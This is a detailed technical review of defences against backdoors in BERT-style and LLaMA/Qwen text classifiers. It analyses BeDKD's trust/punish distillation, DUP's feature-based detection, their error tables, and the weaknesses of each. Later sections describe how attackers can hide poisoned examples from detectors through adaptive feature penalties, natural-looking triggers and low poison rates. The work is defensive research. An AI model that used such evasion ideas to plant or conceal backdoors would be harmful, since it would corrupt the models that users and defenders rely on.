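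A threshold that works for two classes doesn't carry over to a task with more. If a total probability of m moves from some classes to others, the absolute differences add up to 2m, so MEPD is 2m/|Y|. Since m is at most 1, MEPD can't exceed 1 with two classes or 0.5 with four. A threshold of 0.1 flags any review for which m is less than 0.1, but in AG News, which sorts news items into four topics, it flags any item for which m is less than 0.2. With twenty classes, the largest possible MEPD is 0.1, so the same threshold would flag nearly everything. Dividing by 2 instead of |Y| would put every task on the same scale, though the best threshold could still vary between tasks.

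The same arithmetic makes MEPD unsuitable for a model that writes text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, MEPD could never exceed 0.00002. It is also unclear what would count as a flipped label when many answers are acceptable. Wu and colleagues tested BeDKD only on classifiers and left generative models to future work.

They say a defender can set the threshold with a few clean examples, by checking how many of them each candidate value flags. Xie and colleagues suggest much the same for their detector, with a cut-off that rejects about 1% of clean data. It would be sensible to use clean examples that the copy hasn't trained on, since it has probably moved further on those it has. This check measures only how often the detector flags clean examples, so without known poisoned examples the defender can't tell how many of those it misses.

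### How often the detector is wrong

Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of error on SST-2, with the hard loss alone and with the full loss. "Missed" is the percentage of poisoned examples that pass as clean, and "wrongly flagged" is the percentage of clean examples that the detector calls poisoned. (They abbreviate the first of these to FAR, which is easy to misread as a false alarm rate.)

| Trigger | Missed, hard loss only | Missed, both losses | Wrongly flagged, hard loss only | Wrongly flagged, both losses |
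|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 0.92 |
| Fixed sentence | 76.13 | 0.00 | 4.59 | 0.69 |
| Syntax | 66.67 | 42.12 | 3.90 | 1.38 |
| Poetry style | 59.60 | 50.23 | 19.95 | 1.49 |
| GPT-2 continuation | 99.55 | 6.08 | 17.09 | 2.06 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrase | 67.58 | 29.28 | 32.00 | 1.03 |

In the GPT-2 attack, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write in a particular tone continues the text, and the trigger is the style of the added text.

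The soft loss makes a large difference, particularly for the fixed sentence and the GPT-2 continuation. With the hard loss alone, the copy loses much of its backdoor along with its ordinary skill. One likely reason is that the easiest way to reverse every answer is to reverse the output layer, which also turns Negative into Positive for triggered reviews. The copy then no longer matches the original on those reviews.

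The soft loss also reduces the number of clean examples that the detector wrongly flags, which is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues present it as a way to preserve the backdoor mapping, which suggests that it should make little difference to clean examples, or even keep the copy's outputs close to the original's on more of them. Mistakes by the original model may be part of the reason. If it labels a favourable review Negative, a copy that has learned to give reviews the opposite of their correct label will also label it Negative, and the detector will flag the review. A copy that gives both labels similar probabilities won't match the mistake so closely. But these mistakes can't explain all the wrong flags, because in the GPT-3.5 attack the poisoned model got about 17% of clean reviews wrong, while the hard loss alone led to 32% being flagged.

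With both losses, the detector still misses about half the examples with a style trigger and 42% of those with a syntactic one. Wu and colleagues plotted the poisoned model's features and found that reviews with the syntactic trigger lay closer to ordinary reviews of the target class than reviews with inserted words or sentences did. They suggest that such triggers cause subtler changes, which are harder to distinguish from normal signs of a negative review. If the two mappings overlap, retraining that damages one will tend to damage the other.

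Xie and colleagues saw a milder version of this with images. In one attack, the trigger made the model assign each image to the class before its correct one, so the backdoor depended on the model's normal ability to recognise the image. Their detector still worked, with an AUROC of 95.5% compared with an average of 99.0% for ordinary attacks.

Clean-label attacks could be harder for the module to detect than the attacks in the table. When an attacker adds the trigger to a favourable review and labels it Negative, a copy that has partly learned to reverse sentiment will tend to predict Negative even if its backdoor has weakened. If the review with the trigger is unfavourable, its wording pushes the copy towards Positive instead. Wu and colleagues' attacks all assign the attacker's label regardless of content. PSIM detected many clean-label examples, so the approach may still work on them,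 but PSIM used random labels instead of reversed ones.

The error rates probably come from SST-2's small test set rather than the training set that the detector has to search. The 0.92% for rare words is 8 reviews in 872, and the other rates for clean examples also correspond to whole numbers of reviews out of 872. The rates could be somewhat different on the training set, because the poisoned model was trained on those examples with the attacker's labels and may classify them with more confidence.

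### Why missing half of them is acceptable

A detector that misses half the poisoned examples would be a poor way to clean a dataset. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 10% of SST-2, or about 6,700 reviews, with a style trigger. If the defender deleted everything the module flagged and trained a new model on the rest, over 3,300 poisoned reviews would remain, far more than the 200 Iwahana and colleagues used to plant a backdoor.

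BeDKD uses the flagged examples to show the existing model what to unlearn, rather than training a new model on the remaining data. It needs 32 flagged examples for this, and the detector in this example would find over 3,300. Qi and colleagues had already pointed out that imperfect detection can support other defences in this way. The approach assumes that the examples the detector finds are similar enough to those it misses. If the detector caught only the most obviously poetic reviews, the model might unlearn its response to those and still respond to less obvious ones.

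Wrongly flagging a clean example is a bigger concern than missing a poisoned one, because the removal stage trains the model away from its own answers on every flagged example. If a clean review is flagged, the model learns to avoid a correct answer. Wu and colleagues therefore prioritize a low rate of wrong flags over a low rate of misses.

Clean examples greatly outnumber poisoned ones, so wrongly flagging even about 1% of them is a problem. In the style example, the detector would flag about 3,350 poisoned reviews, but also 1.49% of the 60,600 clean ones, or about 900. Around a fifth of the flagged reviews would be clean. The published algorithm goes through the training set in order and stops once it has found 32 examples below the threshold, so about seven of the 32 would be clean. For rare words, where the detector misses no poisoned examples and wrongly flags a smaller share of clean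 ones, two or three would be clean. The share of clean examples among those flagged rises as poisoned examples become rarer, and an attacker can exploit this.

A defender could probably improve on this with little extra work. They could rank all the examples by MEPD and take the 32 lowest, which should include fewer borderline cases. They could also use the labels. Each of these attacks has a single target label, so if most of the flagged reviews are Negative, the defender can discard the Positive ones. Wu and colleagues don't report trying either method. Both would require running the two models over the whole training set, but speed is hardly a problem, as the entire defence took 232 seconds on SST-2.

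The defender also can't use the module to confirm that a model has no backdoor. Given an unpoisoned model and a clean dataset, it would still flag around 1% of the examples, and the removal stage would train the model away from 32 correct answers. When Wu and colleagues applied BeDKD to models without a backdoor, the loss in clean accuracy was modest for a precaution: 0.91 points on SST-2, 1.10 on AG News and 1.40 on OLID, a collection of posts labelled for offensive language.

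### Clean examples from somewhere else

Even a few hundred labelled examples may be hard to get if every available example of the task comes from the suspect dataset. Wu and colleagues tried two substitutes on OLID, posts from a separate collection called HateSpeech and text from GPT-4o, and both worked. The table compares them with OLID's own clean data at the same 10% poisoning rate. The figures are percentages averaged over the six attacks.

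| Source of clean examples | ASR after defence | Clean accuracy after defence |
|---|---|---|
| OLID itself | 1.35 | 83.47 |
| HateSpeech | 1.02 | 81.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 79.42 |

Before the defence, ASR averaged 96.34% and clean accuracy 82.12%. The source of the clean text barely affected how well the defence removed the backdoor, but accuracy was 1.8 points lower with HateSpeech than with OLID's own data and about four points lower with generated text. Wu and colleagues didn't report the detector's error rates for these runs, so some of the lost accuracy may come from worse detection and some from the removal stage, which trains on the same clean examples.

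For flipped labels to break the clean mapping, the poisoned model should already classify the substitute text reasonably well, because otherwise the flipped labels would contradict little that it had learned. The poisoned models classified 82.72% of the HateSpeech posts correctly, about the same as for OLID, and 77.95% of the generated posts. HateSpeech is a fairly easy test because it and OLID both consist of online posts and have nearly the same classification task. The result is therefore little evidence of whether less similar text would work, such as film reviews in place of medical notes.

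Generated text carries an extra risk when the trigger is the style of a language model. GPT-4o's posts could resemble GPT-3.5's paraphrases closely enough to set off the backdoor. Flipping the labels of these supposedly clean examples would then damage the mapping that the module is meant to keep. This doesn't seem to have happened with the paraphrase attack. The poisoned model classified 78.63% of the generated posts correctly, and ASR after the defence was 1.76%.

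The GPT-2 attack is less clear. The poisoned model classified only 66.72% of the generated posts correctly, which could be because some of the offensive ones triggered the backdoor and were labelled not offensive. ASR after the defence was 3.65%, the highest of the six attacks. But HateSpeech, whose posts were not generated by a language model, also had its highest ASR on this attack, at 3.23%.

These tests loosen the requirement on where the clean examples come from, but the examples still need labels because the module has to flip them. The full defence also kept ASR below 2% for all six attacks with just 80 examples per class from SST-2, although accuracy on clean reviews fell to about 85% for the syntactic and GPT-2 triggers, roughly five points lower than with 320 per class.

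## Removing the backdoor by alternating two kinds of distillation

Once the directional mapping module has flagged 32 examples, BeDKD makes a fresh copy of the poisoned model and trains it to keep its answers on clean text and abandon them on the flagged examples. The training on clean text is ordinary self-distillation, which alone does almost nothing to remove a backdoor.

### Why plain self-distillation keeps the backdoor

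Suppose a defender copies a poisoned model, freezes the original as the teacher, and trains the copy to match it on clean reviews. The two models start out identical, so the student's probabilities q equal the teacher's probabilities p on every review. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to each student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, which is therefore zero. Adding a term that matches hidden states doesn't help, because those are identical too. The loss is already zero, so distillation does nothing to remove the backdoor the student copied.

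In practice, the student still changes somewhat during training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, varies the student's answers, and the loss then pulls them back towards the teacher's. If the defender adds correct labels, the student can also learn from reviews that the poisoned model gets wrong. But there are few such reviews, and *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) gives the same explanation for why clean fine-tuning fails on image classifiers.

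The neurons that carry the backdoor may change even less than the rest because clean inputs barely activate them, as *Fine-Pruning* (2018) pointed out for image models. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes poisoned image models as trapped in a "backdoor region" and recommends moving the model further from its starting point. Self-distillation discourages such movement, since any change in the model's outputs on clean inputs raises the loss. To get around this, Li and colleagues first altered the teacher with fine-tuning, and Ding and colleagues did so with split words.

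Wu and colleagues tested plain distillation on SST-2 in an ablation that ran BeDKD without some of its parts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. "Flagged" means the method also used examples found by the directional mapping module.

| Trigger | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Fine-tuning, flagged | Distillation, flagged | Full BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 63.06 | 100.00 | 19.60 | 20.50 | 0.00 |
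| Fixed sentence | 72.07 | 100.00 | 10.59 | 14.41 | 0.00 |
| Syntax | 66.22 | 94.60 | 22.97 | 40.54 | 2.48 |
| Poetry style | 55.50 | 69.60 | 37.39 | 49.78 | 4.86 |
| GPT-2 continuation | 95.05 | 95.72 | 25.90 | 65.77 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrase | 47.30 | 97.52 | 29.73 | 68.69 | 3.15 |
| Average | 66.53 | 92.91 | 24.36 | 43.28 | 1.79 |

With no defence, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 95.95%. Plain distillation lowered it by only three points, and both kinds of inserted trigger still worked every time. Adding flagged examples to ordinary distillation helped a great deal, but more than two in five attacks still succeeded. The alternating procedure stopped nearly all of those, and its average accuracy on clean reviews was 90.52%, only slightly below the 90.89% for distillation with flagged examples.

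The table also suggests that a detector can be good enough even if it misses half the poisoned examples. The module missed roughly half of the poetry and syntactic examples, yet ASR for these triggers fell to 4.86% and 2.48%. The student's unlearning on the examples the module catches evidently carries over to most of those it misses. It may not carry over completely, because the three triggers with the highest remaining ASR are also the three that the module misses most often.

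### Trust and punish distillation

The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Flag 32 poisoned examples in the training set with the directional mapping module.
2. Freeze the poisoned model as the teacher and make a new copy of it as the student.
3. Train the student to match the teacher on the clean examples (trust distillation).
4. Train the student to differ from the teacher on the flagged examples (punish distillation).
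5. Alternate between the two for 50 epochs, then discard the teacher and keep the student.

Let D(x) be the distillation loss on an example x, which grows as the student's output moves away from the teacher's. Leaving out constant weights, the two losses are

L_trust = Σ D(x), over the clean examples

L_punish = −Σ D(x), over the flagged examples

Training lowers L_trust to bring the student closer to the teacher and L_punish to drive the two apart. The temperature is 2.5, which softens the probabilities more than the 1.5 used for the mapping module. On SST-2, with 320 clean reviews per class, one epoch covers 640 clean reviews and 32 flagged ones.

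Both halves of this method had precedents. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) isolates a small set of likely poisoned examples early in training, then applies gradient ascent to them, changing the weights to raise the loss on those examples. The alternation resembles SCRUB, a method from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) for making a model forget part of its training data. In SCRUB, too, the student starts as a copy of the teacher. Training then moves the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the data to be forgotten (the forget set) and keeps them close on the data to be retained.

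Kurmanji and colleagues began alternating between the two goals after simpler versions failed. When they only pushed the student away from the teacher on the forget set, its accuracy on everything else fell as well. When they trained on both goals at once, the loss oscillated, because a step that served one goal could undo progress on the other. Alternating helped, but the result still depended on how many epochs each goal received. With too few pushing epochs, the student began to recover what it had forgotten, and without a final run of retain-only epochs, its accuracy on the retained data suffered. They used between 2 and 10 pushing epochs in their smaller experiments, and found that lowering the learning rate during training was crucial for controlling the oscillation.

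BeDKD pushes for far longer, but with only 32 examples per epoch. A defender who adapts it to another model should probably save a copy of the student after every epoch and track its accuracy on held-out clean text. SCRUB similarly stops after the error on the forget set has risen but before the error on the retained data rises.

### The reversed loss has no lower limit

An ordinary distillation loss, written as a KL divergence, has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the student matches the teacher. Reversing the sign removes this lower limit. For example, the teacher might give Negative a probability of 0.99 on a favourable review that contains the trigger, which softens to 0.863 at T = 2.5. The table shows the part of the punish loss that compares probabilities, for students with different answers.

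| Student's probability for Negative | Punish loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.29 |
| 0.01 | −1.33 |
| 0.000000002 | −6.50 |

By the third row, the student labels the review Positive with 99% confidence, and the backdoor no longer works on it. Training continues because the loss can still fall. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two logits approaches 0.863/2.5, or about 0.35, and stays there, so training keeps pushing the logits to more extreme values. The weight changes that do this may damage answers to other reviews.

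Similar training has badly damaged language models. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) ran gradient ascent alone on text that a model was supposed to forget. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it began to produce gibberish, which the paper calls "catastrophic collapse". Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, saw the same collapse in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose loss on text it was meant to retain exploded within tens of steps.

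In BeDKD, the trust step has to prevent this. If punishing the student on flagged reviews starts to worsen its predictions on clean ones, D rises there, and the next trust step pulls the student back toward the teacher. Plain distillation does this well because it trains the student to copy the teacher, which is also why it preserves a backdoor.

The clean examples protect only the abilities they cover. Film reviews may be enough for a model that only classifies film reviews, but 640 of them would reveal little about damage to a general assistant's arithmetic or French. Even a broad set of retained text may fail to preserve a model's abilities. Yin and colleagues also tested GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text to be retained. At 1 billion parameters the model kept much of its general ability, but at 8 billion it could barely answer questions about real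 authors and world facts.

Other losses avoid the problem by weakening the push. *Negative Preference Optimization* uses a loss that pushes against an answer less as the model's probability for that answer falls below its original value. *BLADE* (2026) trains the model to become uncertain on the text it should forget, and stops pushing once the uncertainty reaches a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its loss stays between zero and a fixed limit. The trust step would have less to repair with either loss, but uncertainty is a poor target for a film-review classifier, which has to choose a label.

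### Where the model goes when it moves away

The reversed loss pushes the model away from an answer, which with two classes is nearly the same as pushing it toward the right one. For example, when a favourable review contains the trigger, the attacker's label is Negative, and the only other label is Positive.

A student can also differ from its teacher by becoming surer of Negative. In the example above, if the student's probability of Negative rose from 0.99 to 0.999999998, the punish loss would fall to −0.70. When the student is an exact copy, the slope is zero, so comparing probabilities doesn't push it in either direction. Dropout probably helps, since it tends to make confident answers less confident and the reversed loss then amplifies the difference. A term based on the flagged example's label would remove the ambiguity, because reversing it always lowers the probability of that label.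 The measured fall in ASR shows that the students did move away from the attacker's label.

A flagged review may also be truly negative, as in a clean-label attack. In that case the attacker's label is correct, so training the student to move away from it teaches the student a wrong answer.

When there are more than two classes, the punish loss pushes the model away from the attacker's label but doesn't help it choose among the others. In AG News, a sports story that the backdoor sends to Business could end up in any of the other three topics. The surviving clean mapping probably favours Sports, and the trust step helps keep that mapping intact. ASR counts only stories that end up with the attacker's label, so a sports story moved from Business to World counts as a success for the defence. Accuracy on triggered inputs would be a better measure.

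Free text can go wrong in far more ways. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that gradient ascent can make a token less likely by lowering its score or by raising the scores of other, unspecified tokens. Suppose a backdoor makes an assistant refuse harmless requests with "I can't help with that." Applying gradient ascent to this sentence might produce a helpful answer, but it might equally produce "Sorry, I'm unable to assist" or nonsense. This is one of the harder problems in extending BeDKD to generative models.

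For a classifier, the defender could read the 32 flagged examples and correct their labels by hand in a few minutes. The student could then learn the right answers through an ordinary loss, which has a lower bound and a definite target for any number of classes. Clean examples flagged by mistake would do no harm, since they would keep their correct labels.

### Results on three datasets

The main comparison covers six attacks on each dataset. The table gives average ASR, followed by average accuracy on clean text after BeDKD, all in per cent.

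| Dataset | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | W2SDefense | BeDKD | Clean accuracy after BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.95 | 66.53 | 27.25 | 1.79 | 90.52 |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 97.81 | 84.41 | 17.61 | 1.27 | 81.97 |
| AG News (news topics) | 99.19 | 60.47 | 3.34 | 0.81 | 93.52 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the attack success rate falls from 97.65% to 1.29%. This is a drop of 96 percentage points, or a relative reduction of about 98%, the figure in the abstract.

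BeDKD's lead over W2SDefense, which distils from a separate clean teacher, is large on SST-2 and OLID. On AG News the lead is only 2.5 points, and W2SDefense keeps slightly more clean accuracy (93.95%). AG News was the only task where W2SDefense had the task's own clean data, so BeDKD's advantage may lie mostly in working better when such data is scarce, which is the situation these defences are meant for.

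Clean accuracy hardly changes on AG News, where it was 93.63% before the defence. On OLID it rises from 80.56% to 81.97%. Much of that gain comes from the GPT-3.5 paraphrase attack, where accuracy rises from 73.95% to 83.37%. This attack's trigger is probably so similar to ordinary writing that some posts without it also activate the backdoor, and removing the backdoor would correct those mistakes. The defence lowers the clean accuracy of a model that never had a backdoor by about a point.

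More clean data does not improve the removal. Wu and colleagues kept the number of flagged examples at 32 and varied the number of clean reviews from SST-2. Averaged over the six attacks, the results were:

| Clean reviews per class | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.85 | 87.62 |
| 160 | 1.38 | 90.05 |
| 320 | 1.79 | 90.52 |
| 640 | 3.41 | 90.71 |

Average ASR rises with each increase in clean data, though the paper describes the change as a small fluctuation. For the poetry trigger, it goes from 4.86% with 320 reviews per class to 10.09% with 640. With more clean reviews, the trust step has more influence relative to the punish step and pulls the student back towards a teacher that still has the backdoor. A defender who finds extra clean data should probably flag more poisoned examples to match. This would also speed up training, since the student converged faster with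 more flagged examples, especially against the syntactic and poetry triggers.

The right balance could vary between attacks, but BeDKD is still easier to set up than MBTSAD, which needed different loss weights for each attack. BeDKD worked against all six triggers on SST-2 with a single setting of 320 clean examples per class and 32 flagged ones, and 160 clean examples per class would have worked about as well.

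BeDKD is also much faster than competing defenses. It took 232 seconds on SST-2, compared with over 4,000 for W2SDefense and over 30,000 for TextGuard, which trains separate classifiers on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

### When the attack success rate is too low

A classifier trained on clean SST-2 data misclassifies about 8% of reviews, so if its errors are spread evenly across both classes, it should have an ASR of around 8% even when the trigger has no effect. After BeDKD, the ASR for the rare-word trigger was 0.00%. The student labelled none of the 444 positive reviews containing the trigger as Negative, although it misclassified 86 of 872 ordinary reviews.

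If the student were ignoring the trigger, it could have achieved this result only by making all 86 mistakes on negative reviews, mislabelling one in five of them and no positive ones. It seems more plausible that the trigger now pushes the student towards Positive. The same pattern appears on OLID, where the defended model got nearly 19% of ordinary posts wrong but the fixed-sentence trigger still had an ASR of 0.00%.

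This is expected from a loss that keeps pushing the student after it has changed its answer. SCRUB can overshoot too. In one of Kurmanji and colleagues' image experiments, the student misclassified 40.8% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 28.8% for a model retrained without them, so its error rate was higher than not having seen the images would explain.

If BeDKD overshoots, it leaves a weaker backdoor with the opposite effect. Anyone who knew the original trigger could add it to a negative review to make the model more likely to classify the review as positive. Neither ASR nor clean accuracy can reveal this, because neither is measured on negative reviews that contain the trigger. One could test for it by adding the trigger to negative reviews and checking whether accuracy falls.

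SCRUB's "rewinding" procedure is a possible remedy. It saves a copy of the student after each epoch and returns to the saved copy whose error on the forgotten data is closest to a reference error for data the model has never seen. A BeDKD defender could label a few dozen more flagged reviews by hand, keep them out of training and choose the epoch at which the student classifies them about as well as ordinary reviews. This would detect both too much and too little punishment, provided the sample contained truly negative reviews.

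### How far the results can be trusted

Some of the baseline figures appear to contain a copying error. For the GPT-3.5 paraphrase attack, three competing defences each have the same ASR on SST-2 as on OLID: 88.71% for TextGuard, 93.07% for ONION (which deletes words that make a sentence less natural) and 95.16% for IMBERT (which looks for words with an outsized influence on the model's answer). All three are unlikely to match to two decimal places on different datasets by chance.

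The figures probably belong to OLID. After rounding, they match 550, 577 and 590 posts out of 620, the total that fits the other OLID results for this attack. The attack's other SST-2 results match whole numbers out of 444, but these three figures don't. The mistake doesn't affect BeDKD's own numbers, but it makes the SST-2 averages for these three defences unreliable. ONION and IMBERT were unlikely to do well against a paraphrase anyway, because they were built to find inserted words.

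A more serious limitation is that Wu and colleagues tested only classifiers based on BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards. GradDiff held up in smaller models but collapsed at 8 billion parameters, so the balance between trust and punish distillation may also fail in much larger models.

They also used only one random seed. Training that pushes in two directions can be unstable, and a single run doesn't show how often it fails. The fall from 96% to 2% is far too large to be luck, particularly as it recurs across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but smaller differences are less certain. On SST-2, each review accounts for 0.23 points of ASR, so the gap between 2.48% for syntax and 3.15% for the GPT-3.5 paraphrase is a difference of three reviews.

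The sensitivity test on OLID compared poisoning rates of 10% and 5%. Average ASR after the defence was 1.35% and 1.28% respectively, so halving the rate made no real difference. But an attacker may need much less than 5%, and Iwahana and colleagues planted backdoors with about 1%. If an attacker poisoned 1% of SST-2 with the poetry trigger and the detector's error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag about 340 poisoned reviews and 990 clean ones. Around 24 of the 32 flagged reviews that BeDKD uses would then be clean, so the punish step would mostly push the student away from correct answers, with only about eight poisoned examples for unlearning the backdoor.

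None of the six attacks was adaptive, meaning designed by someone who knew how BeDKD works. An adaptive attacker could try to make poisoned examples hard to flag, or to tie the trigger so closely to ordinary meaning that penalizing the model's response to the trigger would also damage its handling of ordinary text.

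## When the attacker hides poisoned examples from the detector

BeDKD can't unlearn a backdoor unless its detector finds poisoned examples, so an attacker can prevent the removal by hiding those examples from the detector. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on another defence that detects poisoned examples and then unlearns the backdoor.

### Flagging inputs by their internal features

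Hu and colleagues designed DUP (AAAI, March 2026) for a defender who has downloaded a finished model and has some clean examples but not the training data. The defender runs the detector on inputs as they arrive and uses the flagged ones to repair the model.

The detector works on the feature vectors (hidden states) of each layer. Clean examples form a cloud of points in each layer, and an input with a trigger often lies outside it. Some layers show this better than others. DUP scores each layer by how well it separates clean examples into their classes, comparing the spread between classes with the spread within them, and keeps the best three. In each of these layers, it measures how far the input is from the centre of the cloud, using the Mahalanobis distance:

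M(x) = √((f(x) − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − c))

Here f(x) is the input's feature vector, c is the average feature vector of clean examples, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A deviation adds more to the distance if clean examples vary little in that direction. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input that is 5 away from the average in only the first feature has a distance of 5, while one that is 5 away in only the second has a distance of 0.5.

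A spectral score measures how the features change from layer to layer. DUP subtracts each layer's vector from the next layer's and stacks the differences in a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into separate directions of change and gives the size of each. The score is the largest size divided by the sum of all sizes, so sizes of 6, 2 and 2 give 0.6. A high score means one direction dominates, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of a trigger.

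DUP puts both scores on a common scale and adds them, weighting distance at 0.9 and the spectral score at 0.1. The defender sets the threshold so that it flags 5% of a held-out set of clean examples. Detection still worked reasonably well with 200 clean examples, but only 100 of those were used to set the threshold, so its value depended on about five examples.

### Unlearning the flagged inputs

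The poisoned model becomes the frozen teacher, and a copy with added LoRA weights becomes the student. Training minimises

L = −λ₁ · KL(q ‖ p) + λ₂ · CE(y, q)

where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The first term pushes the student away from the teacher on flagged inputs, and the second trains it on the correct labels of clean ones. In an ablation on BERT, the backdoor largely survived without the first term, and the model became unusable without the second. The published algorithm treats every unflagged input as clean, but live inputs arrive without labels, so in practice the defender would need labelled examples for the second term.

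DUP puts the student first in the KL divergence, whereas ordinary distillation puts the teacher first. DUP's order limits how far the reversed loss can fall. If the teacher gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 and the only other label 0.01, the divergence peaks at ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, when the student is certain of the other label. BeDKD's reversed loss has no such limit. With more than two classes, DUP's divergence is largest when the student is certain of the label to which the teacher gave the lowest probability, and that label may well be wrong.

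### Results on four models

Hu and colleagues tested DUP on BERT, BART, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B after poisoning 20% of the training data. Each cell in the SST-2 table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that the detector missed, followed by the attack success rate (ASR) after removal.

| Trigger | BERT | BART | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.00 / 1.64 | 0.22 / 3.84 | 32.13 / 1.43 | 0.44 / 0.22 |
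| Fixed sentence | 0.00 / 0.22 | 2.96 / 2.19 | 1.10 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Bible style | 32.13 / 5.81 | 0.55 / 3.18 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.00 |
| Syntax | 43.97 / 5.48 | 9.76 / 1.21 | 24.12 / 0.66 | 13.05 / 0.00 |

Before removal, the attack success rate was between 81.69% and 100%. As with BeDKD, unlearning worked even where the detector missed a third or more of the triggered inputs. The detector missed 10.04% of triggered inputs on average and wrongly flagged 6.74% of clean inputs, above the intended 5%. It missed fewer triggered inputs on the other two datasets, 2.60% for Yelp reviews and 6.39% for AG News.

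The larger models lost more accuracy on clean reviews. BERT lost less than two points in every case and LLaMA lost up to about four, but Qwen fell from 95.66% to 83.53% after DUP removed the fixed-sentence backdoor. Qwen then misclassified about one clean review in six but never gave a triggered review the attacker's label, which is the same sign of overshooting that BeDKD showed on SST-2.

The results may also somewhat overstate how well unlearning removes the backdoor. The detection and ASR percentages both correspond to a set of 912 triggered reviews, and Hu and colleagues don't describe a separate set for unlearning. If the student trained on some of the reviews later used to measure ASR, it would do better on those than on new ones.

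### Training poisoned examples to look clean

An attacker who trains the model can penalize differences between the internal features of poisoned examples and those of clean examples of the target class. This moves the poisoned examples' features closer to the clean ones, so distance becomes a much weaker sign of poisoning. Hu and colleagues tried this on BERT with SST-2. The table gives the results after DUP, in per cent.

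| Trigger | ASR, ordinary attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary attack | Clean accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 1.64 | 3.51 | 88.96 | 89.62 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.22 | 0.00 | 90.17 | 89.62 |
| Bible style | 5.81 | 12.28 | 90.06 | 90.94 |
| Syntax | 5.48 | 8.44 | 89.13 | 86.49 |

Average ASR rose from 3.29% to 6.06%. Hu and colleagues call this a slight decline in performance, which is fair for the average, but ASR for the style trigger more than doubled to 12.28%. That is higher than the repaired model's error rate of about 9% on ordinary reviews, so some of that backdoor probably survived.

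Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the disguised inputs the detector missed, so the detector may have kept working, or the unlearning may have succeeded with fewer examples. They also don't report the adaptive attack's ASR before the defence. The added penalty could have weakened the backdoor, in which case DUP would account for less of the low ASR afterwards.

They suggest that the spectral score still helps when the distances shrink. It may, but it has only a tenth of the total weight, so it must be nine times as many standard deviations from normal as the distance score to count equally. Removing it barely affected detection of the ordinary attacks on BERT. Even for the syntactic trigger, where it helped most, the AUROC fell only from 90.34% to 89.30%. Detection figures for the adaptive attack would show whether the spectral score helps there.

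The same disguise could work better against BeDKD's mapping module. If a poisoned review has nearly the same features as a truly negative one, retraining that changes the module's output for one will tend to change its output for the other, and the detector will classify both as clean. Unlearning the poisoned review would also disturb the model's outputs for truly negative reviews.

BeDKD assumes that the attacker only supplies data, so the attacker can't add a penalty to the training loss. They can still choose a trigger that resembles ordinary writing. DUP's detector and BeDKD's both miss over 40% of examples poisoned with a syntactic trigger on BERT, even though no one trained the model to make those examples look clean.

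Some backdoors may escape detection even if the attacker does nothing to hide them. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines GAPERON, a family of models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data. It suggests that such backdoors can use the same parts of the model that do its normal work. A detector that looks for unusual activations would then find little.

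### When poisoned examples are rare

An attacker can also make detection harder by using fewer poisoned examples. Let r be the share of the training set that is poisoned, m the share of poisoned examples that the detector misses, and a the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged examples that are truly poisoned is

r(1 − m) / (r(1 − m) + (1 − r)a)

For syntactic triggers on SST-2, BeDKD's mapping module has m = 42.12% and a = 1.38%. The next table applies these rates to the 67,349 training reviews. Its results are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that the error rates stay the same as poison becomes rarer.

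| Poison rate | Poisoned reviews flagged | Clean reviews flagged | Share truly poisoned | Poisoned reviews among 32 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,949 | 883 | 69% | 22 |
| 1% | 390 | 920 | 30% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 39 | 928 | 4% | 1 |

Below a poison rate of about 2.3%, most of the flagged reviews are clean. The real figures could be worse, because a model trained on fewer poisoned examples may respond to the trigger less confidently, and the detector would then miss more of the poisoned reviews.

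DUP has a bigger problem when triggered inputs are rare because it raises more false alarms. At its error rates for the same kind of trigger on BERT, if 5% of all inputs were triggered, 32% of the inputs it flagged would be triggered. That share would fall to 8% if 1% of inputs were triggered, and to about 1% if 0.1% were. Triggered inputs could easily be that rare in live traffic.

Filters like BeDKD's flag some examples even when none are poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports the same problem with a filter for image and text data.

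### What punish distillation does to clean examples

BeDKD's punish loss combines the reversed distillation loss with the reversed ordinary loss on the given label. Suppose the detector flags a favourable review that the model correctly classifies as Positive with probability 0.97. The given label is right, so training lowers the probability of the correct answer.

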